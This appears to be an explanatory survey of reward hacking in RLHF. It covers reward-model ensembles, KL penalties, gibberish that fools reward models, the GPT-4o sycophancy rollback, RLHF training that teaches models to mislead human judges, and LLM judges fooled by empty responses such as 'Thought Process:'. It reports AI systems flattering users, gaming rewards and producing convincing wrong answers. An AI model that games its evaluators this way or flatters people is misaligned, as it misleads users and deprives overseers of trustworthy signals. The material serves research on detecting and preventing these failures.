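In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human comparisons to study how different the members of an ensemble need to be. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. One kind of ensemble combined models with different pretraining seeds, and the other combined models that differed only in fine-tuning.

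Eisenstein and colleagues first had to put the reward models' scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on score differences, so one model could score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than another model does and fit the comparisons equally well. The lowest score in the ensemble would then always come from the same model. To prevent this, they added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

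The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, including about answers that models with different pretraining scored much lower.

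Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. Under best-of-n, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, according to a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for those whose members had different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores still fell during some runs, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles that varied in pretraining. A separate language model used as a judge detected more of these declines, so an evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it checks may miss some of the damage.

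Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for faults that no ensemble had prevented. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. A policy trained to write factually consistent news summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers, so its summaries contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

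None of the three scoring methods can correct such faults. If every member adds half a point for a list, the mean and the lowest score both rise by half a point and the variance stays the same. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can wrongly extend the same pattern.

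Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as several scoring layers on one shared network, or a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several. The lower-compute versions that Eisenstein and colleagues discuss all start from one pretrained model, so they lack the variety that helped most in these experiments.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

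Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied whether limiting divergence can produce real gains when the reward model makes errors. They wrote the proxy score U as the answer's true quality V plus an error X, and showed that the result depends on how often extreme errors occur.

Suppose first that V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution over the starting policy's answers. The policy that maximises average U minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). This raises the averages of V and X by 1/β each, at a divergence of 1/β² nats. If β is 0.5, the proxy score rises by 4 and true quality by 2, so half the gain is real, as in regressional Goodhart with equal variances. Lowering β to 0.25 doubles both gains.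 Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed (roughly, extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast), and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Now suppose that an error larger than t occurs with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed. A new policy could copy the starting policy except that it gives answers with errors above 1,000 once in a hundred times instead of once in a billion. Its average proxy score would rise by at least 10. Raising the probability of a rare event from q to α produces a divergence of roughly

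α log(α/q),

which is 0.01 × log(10⁷), or 0.16 nats. If the policy instead gave answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, its average score would again rise by at least 10, and the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. True quality would hardly change, because nearly all the answers would come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. With normally distributed errors, raising the average error by 10 costs at least 50 nats.

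The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could still allow real gains. If a developer caps the divergence, however, they expect the real gain to be close to zero.

They also checked whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, had heavy tails. Most of the score distributions were close to normal, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores. If a chatbot gave the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its responses, it would diverge from its normal behaviour by 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, but these results suggest the two models' errors are light-tailed.

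Light tails protect quality only if the errors are also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues believe they are not. Suppose an evaluator scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive noise, so stricter selection can't keep raising average quality beyond one standard deviation above the mean. Kwa and colleagues think this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. They also think the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

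Capping the reward would rule out extreme errors, but it can create new errors when the true rewards are extreme. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to choose a large loss over a huge one.

### Gibberish with top scores

Kwa and colleagues had warned that a stronger search might find much higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found such scores in a different reward model, which ranked first on the public test RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to search for meaningless text that the model scored highly. The strings they found mix repeated fragments with tokens from several languages.

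GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts scored 17.48 on average, while two sets of gibberish strings averaged 33.64 and 43.78. In the first set, 97.6% of the strings outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and in the second set all of them did. The larger gap, 26.3 points, implies under the Bradley–Terry formula that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer about four times in a trillion.

Strings of random tokens received an average score of −3.42, so the reward model doesn't score all unfamiliar text highly. A developer could test it on thousands of random strings and miss a problem that optimisation reliably exposes.

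A KL penalty helps against this kind of error because an ordinary chatbot almost never writes such strings. The best sequence Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of about e^(−1,340). If a gibberish string were equally unlikely, producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.26 points and the KL divergence by about 13 nats. But a penalty protects much less against faults in fluent text, such as padding or false confidence, because the starting policy already produces them fairly often.

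### Editing the reward model's last layer

Once developers have examples of such faults, they can try to correct the reward model itself. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of answers that cover 13 patterns of reward hacking. Each pair contains a good answer and a flawed one, which might invent an authority or leave out a necessary caveat. In the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, the flawed answers are almost exactly as long as the good ones.

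Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The models gave the good answer the higher score in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but every model did poorly in some areas. One with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time when the flawed version was missing its caveats.

Their repair, HARVE, changes only the last step of the calculation. The network turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers h, and the score is the weighted sum w · h. For each pattern that they want to correct, the researchers take the pairs that fool the model and compute the average difference in h between the flawed and the good answers. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction v. For a single pattern, the new weights are

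w_new = w − α (w · v) v,

and for several patterns the method removes the part of w that lies in any combination of their directions.

If α is 1, the flawed and good answers in the fooled pairs receive equal scores on average, because the edit removes the effect of their average difference on the score. The good answers score higher on average only if α is greater than 1, and the researchers used separate data to choose values between 1.1 and 2.5. The edit requires no further network training.

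For each model, the researchers selected the three or four legal and policy patterns on which it did worst. They compared HARVE with fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with general comparisons. On the selected patterns, the eight models' average rate of correct preferences was 62% originally, 70% after the better kind of fine-tuning and 86% after HARVE. These averages come from the paper's results for individual models and imply larger gains for HARVE than the 21.1 and 13.7 points its text reports. On the other patterns, HARVE lowered the rate in three of the eight models, by at most 1.9 points.

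The test used new pairs with the same patterns, so it measures how well HARVE fixes known faults. Liu and colleagues did not train any policy against an edited reward model, and a policy in training could find directions in h that none of their examples revealed.

### Adding penalties while the policy trains

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, looked for faults during training instead. Every five training steps in their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty, written as a short description of the habit. A smaller language model then checks every new answer against all the current penalties. The reward is

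r(x, y) = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

Dynalize drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it. The reward model still supplies the main measure of quality.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying as a counsellor and writing short stories. They measured quality with outside benchmarks, one scored from 1 to 6 and the other from 0 to 100.

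| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising after the benchmark scores had started to fall. The policy also became repetitive. By the end, about 60% of its counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize can respond to a pattern only after it has begun to appear, so the "Okay" openings spread just as quickly until a penalty for them took effect.

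Language models graded both benchmarks, and one of them also wrote the penalties. Two other models gave the counselling conversations similar grades, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of grader. Neither comparison shows what patients or readers would prefer.

Baldo and colleagues used the list of discovered habits to test retraining directly. They made about 15,000 new pairs for the counselling task, each matching a high-scoring answer with no penalties to an answer to the same prompt with at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples in the original training set and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

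The policy then exploited the retrained model too. Its benchmark score rose and later fell while its reward kept climbing, and Dynalize's new penalties were mostly for different habits. The new pairs had probably corrected many of the known faults, but they did not prevent the decline. The retrained model again gave better results with Dynalize than alone.

Wolf and colleagues had found larger benefits from retraining, but they ran four rounds and collected new comparisons on the policy's answers each time. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, on pairs selected using the old reward model's scores. The second result is good evidence that one round of retraining isn't enough, but weaker evidence about what repeated rounds could achieve.

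### When a proxy cannot be hacked

These experiments do not show whether a sufficiently good proxy could make reward hacking impossible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. When the policy can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy meets this condition only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

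A choice between three actions shows why. The proxy below ranks the actions correctly but gets the distances between them wrong.

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy that always chooses B has a true reward of 9 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that chooses A 20% of the time and C 80% of the time has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 2. Moving from the first policy to the second doubles the proxy reward and lowers the true reward by 7.

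This happens because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action. Unless the two rewards value every change in these frequencies in the same proportion, some change will raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues show that leaving terms out of a reward, or ignoring small differences between outcomes, usually doesn't prevent this.

Restricting the set of policies makes the condition easier to meet. If a policy must always choose the same action, the only possible policies are A, B and C, and the proxy in the table is unhackable because it ranks them correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist for deterministic policies and for any finite set of policies. A developer who uses a proxy only to choose between ten saved versions of a model needs it to rank just those ten correctly. Training changes a policy's probabilities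 continuously, so the proxy must rank many more policies correctly.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker standard. It requires the proxy to correlate with true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and counts a result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove, under its assumptions, that the best policy for its repaired proxy does no worse than the reference policy. By this definition, the policies that Gao and colleagues trained past the peak in gold reward were not reward hacking as long as their gold reward stayed above its starting level.

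## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers testing a remedy can use a gold score to see when quality starts to fall, but a company with a chatbot in daily use has no such score and relies heavily on users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in a trial had liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily.

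OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

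The model complimented users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives the example of a user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe". The chatbot told the user that the plan had potential. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

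### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. It says the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination the changes may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

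Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 0.6 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs signal 0.3, the flattering answer is 0.10 behind overall and training discourages it. With equal weights it is 0.10 ahead, and training makes the model more flattering. Several small changes can have the same effect. If the flattering answer starts 0.10 behind and three changes each raise its score by 0.04, it stays behind when any one change is tested alone but is 0.02 ahead when all three are combined. OpenAI often tests such adjustments separately before combining them.

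User feedback very likely contributed to the change, but neither post reports an ablation in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal mattered. OpenAI was more definite in the first post, where it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues at the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, are firmer still. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, but they don't describe how the teams established this.

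### Why the trials did not stop the release

Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. These tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same evidence that the new reward signal was based on. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of good advice would therefore do well in such a test.

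The trial may even have added to the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. They released the one known internally as HH, which stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. This was a small case of best-of-n sampling, with whole models in place of answers and users as the evaluator.

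Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. By both accounts, the company gave more weight to the trial results than to its testers' doubts.

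OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to invite volunteers to try some models before release, and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide than an instant reaction, but it may still miss the harm from bad advice, because a person who acts on the advice may never connect the outcome with the chatbot.

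The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. The restored version dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of those updates, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### An accurate evaluator of approval

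In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality fell because the proxy mispredicted its gold standard's scores. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reward the wrong behavior even without such errors. Suppose 80% of users would approve of a flattering answer and 70% of a frank one. An evaluator that predicted both figures exactly would still teach the learner to flatter. Neither more ratings of the same kind nor an ensemble would correct this, because the predictions are already accurate.

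Evidence that people sometimes reward sycophancy was available well before the update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user asked "Are you sure?" after an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In other tests, accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

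The researchers then looked for the cause in the reward model used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they wrote a short correction and had a language model write both a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above the short correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates the bias toward agreement, because the short correction gave no details and the agreeing answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest among 4,096 drafts. The reward model usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

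Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions and had no personal reason to want agreement, so their mistakes came from being unable to tell which answer was right. A user who holds the misconception may be a worse judge.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some forms of it, and reduced them more when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the dialogue. Some forms grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that training began.

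More recent work suggests that the bias towards agreement in human comparisons is weak on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers in three public datasets for how far they agreed with a claim made by the user. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had also analysed, the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did in 35.5% of cases, and less in 24.9%. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

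The datasets behind this average differ widely. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries compare answers, it was −2.3 points. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT resemble Chatbot Arena votes more than Community Alignment comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train models on these data, and training can enlarge a weak preference, as it did with lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment.

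### Training that makes mistakes harder to see

Flattery is fairly easy to notice, as the complaints about HH showed, but training on approval can also produce wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems with known correct results. They used PPO to train language models with 7 billion parameters, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

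The table shows the change in how often people approved of the answers, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers people accepted as right. The researchers measured that rate on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval, points | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on careful human judgements | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
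| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. One program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

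The judges spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small and the judges were short of time, so the rates may differ in other settings. But people who press a thumbs-up button are unlikely to spend three minutes checking the answer first.

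### How users' reactions change the next evaluator

Stiennon and colleagues kept their labels consistent by instructing labellers and checking their work. A company can't do this with its users. The model it releases also affects who keeps using the service, what they ask and how they rate the answers, so the next evaluator learns from different ratings.

An evaluator trained on user ratings can come to favour flattery even if nobody's taste changes, because a flattering model can change who uses the service. Suppose half of a service's users approve of 90% of flattering answers and 70% of frank ones, while the other half approve of 60% and 80% (all invented figures). Each style gets 75% approval overall, so the evaluator learns no preference. If a slightly flattering model drives away some of the second group until that group makes up only 40% of users, approval is 78% for flattering answers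 and 74% for frank ones, and an evaluator trained on the new ratings favours flattery. If the company trains its next model with that evaluator, more of the second group may leave.

An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) supports parts of this account. The 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. An evaluator trained on the participants' ratings would learn to prefer the sycophantic chatbot despite these effects.

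*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, in real use, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. It warns about the incentives that training reward models on such feedback would create.

No study here follows a service through several rounds of feedback and retraining. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to come back after one conversation, not whether they did. The GPT-4o update was in general use for only a few days, too short for this loop to explain it. But OpenAI did say that many more people were seeking deeply personal advice than a year before. In such conversations, neither the user nor the company can easily check whether an answer was right.

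### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI's own measurements suggest that its default model became less sycophantic when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and the company lists this among GPT-5's main advances. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts also found GPT-5 safer for people in distress.

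But some users found GPT-5 cold, and by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The next default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October update to its predecessor in OpenAI's tests on mental health and emotional reliance. Those tests cover problems related to sycophancy but don't measure it directly.

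Sycophancy was still common across the industry in 2025. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts by people who, in the view of other Reddit users, had behaved badly. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The journal version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus but not the newest releases, on 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. The rate of undue agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. Cheng and colleagues used a different test, so the two sets of results can't show a trend. But the lowest rates show that a chatbot can avoid most undue agreement on this kind of test.

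When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model that OpenAI had rolled back. A profile of a different person made little difference. Because the users were synthetic, these figures don't estimate how often real users encounter the problem, but they support OpenAI's suspicion in 2025 that memory can make sycophancy worse.

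## Language models as judges of answers

Three months before the GPT-4o update, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its developers avoided learned evaluators wherever a simple rule would work. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on problems that a computer program can check. For a mathematics question, the model put its final answer in a marked box, and the program gave a reward of 1 if that answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the program ran the model's code against a set of tests.

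Guo and colleagues kept reward models out of this part of the training because they had seen that policies tend to exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward model would have taken a lot of compute and complicated the process. R1-Zero, a version trained only with rule-based rewards, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME problems.

But R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which such rules can't grade. For R1, the researchers added two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the helpfulness labels by comparing each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. The researchers kept only the pairs with a clear preference, and they kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length to limit length bias.

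The last stage of R1's training had 1,700 steps, and the researchers used these reward models only in the final 400 because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. In one run shown in the paper's supplement, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. Programming problems have checkable solutions, so a second reward model's errors can't explain the decline. The decline shows that the model's reasoning got worse, but not whether its replies also became less helpful.

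Even this short use of preference rewards seems to have helped. During the last stage, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general replies, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. The stage also included more training on reasoning, so the reward models may not account for the whole gain. GPT-4 Turbo graded the test, so the gain reflects another language model's judgments.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

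Rules can fail even on questions with a definite answer. If the known answer is 0.75 and the model writes "three quarters", a program that compares the two texts will reject a correct response. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based checker on VerifyBench, a set of answers with human-checked labels. The checker was right 67% of the time, while several language models were right about 95% of the time. For mathematical proofs there may be no usable rule at all, which is why Guo and colleagues left them out of R1's training.

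Developers use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and it outputs YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. It only has to decide whether the response reaches the same answer as the reference, not solve the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore differences in format and to output NO if the response is unclear or incomplete.

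DeepSeek used a judge like this in a more limited way. DeepSeek-V3 compared some of the model's solutions with reference answers, and the researchers kept the ones it judged correct as examples for R1 to imitate. If the judge accepted a wrong solution, that solution would enter the training set. But the judge wasn't rewarding the policy at every step, so the policy had no chance to learn which wrong answers the judge would accept.

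### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues discovered that a judge can accept responses containing no answer when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions, with a model ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 other questions, its whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases, and most of the others were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct, although it had the reference answers.

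A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. Unlike the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin an answer, and the policy only had to stop after those words.

The researchers tested a range of judges with ten responses that contain no answer to find out how common the flaw was. Four were just a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Thought process:" or the word "Solution" in several languages. They tried each response on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general science. The table compares the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench with their false-positive rates on these responses. The worst case is the highest rate for any single response on any single set of questions.

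| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | False positives, average | False positives, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.50% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.30% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.15% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.05% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.00% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.70% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts empty responses more than four times as often. A developer who chose a judge by its VerifyBench accuracy would miss this difference.

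Among the Qwen2.5 models used as judges, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the best combination of accuracy and robustness, and false positives increased again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution, so the policy's response hardly matters. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

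Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. This combination lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from many subjects, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on school arithmetic.

Banning the known openings wouldn't solve the problem either. The researchers searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for others with similar meanings. One result, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the arithmetic questions.

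### Training a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then trained a more robust judge. They started from a public dataset of 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B had labelled as right or wrong. They added 20,000 responses written by GPT-4o-mini, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled wrong. A typical example contains only the statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average". None of the ten test responses appeared in the new data.

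Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of empty responses on average. A version that other researchers had trained on the original 160,000 examples accepted 1.1%, and the version also trained on the 20,000 additions accepted 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training as a judge. The additions mattered more in the worst case, where they lowered the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Accuracy on VerifyBench hardly changed, at 95.00% without the additions and 94.45% with them.

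The judge learned to reject empty responses even though its labels came from the model that had rewarded "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run. That model's judgments of ordinary attempts were mostly correct. But the tests used a small set of fixed responses, and a policy in training can produce others.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy can be rewarded only for responses that it actually produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, therefore combine two measurements, both of which a developer can make before training. The exposure of a pattern, such as answering with only "Thought process:", is

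exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of responses in each training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of

256 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 6.1,

or about six wrongly rewarded responses per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces only 0.3% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first.

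They tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based program recorded which answers were correct, but the policy never received its results. The researchers tracked 14 patterns, including a lone "{", a bare claim that the answer is correct, and text made to look like a system message.

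The policy almost never produced these patterns on its own. They made up 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would reward a pattern only about once in 36 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore introduced the patterns before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by the patterns. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the shares, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how often a judge accepted it.

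The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each and used seven judges. Four of the judges each trained all three versions of the policy, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for 24 runs. The other three judges added nine runs on hard problems. The last three runs were controls with no planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

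Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the policy's starting rate. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest starting rate in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked highest on neither rate.

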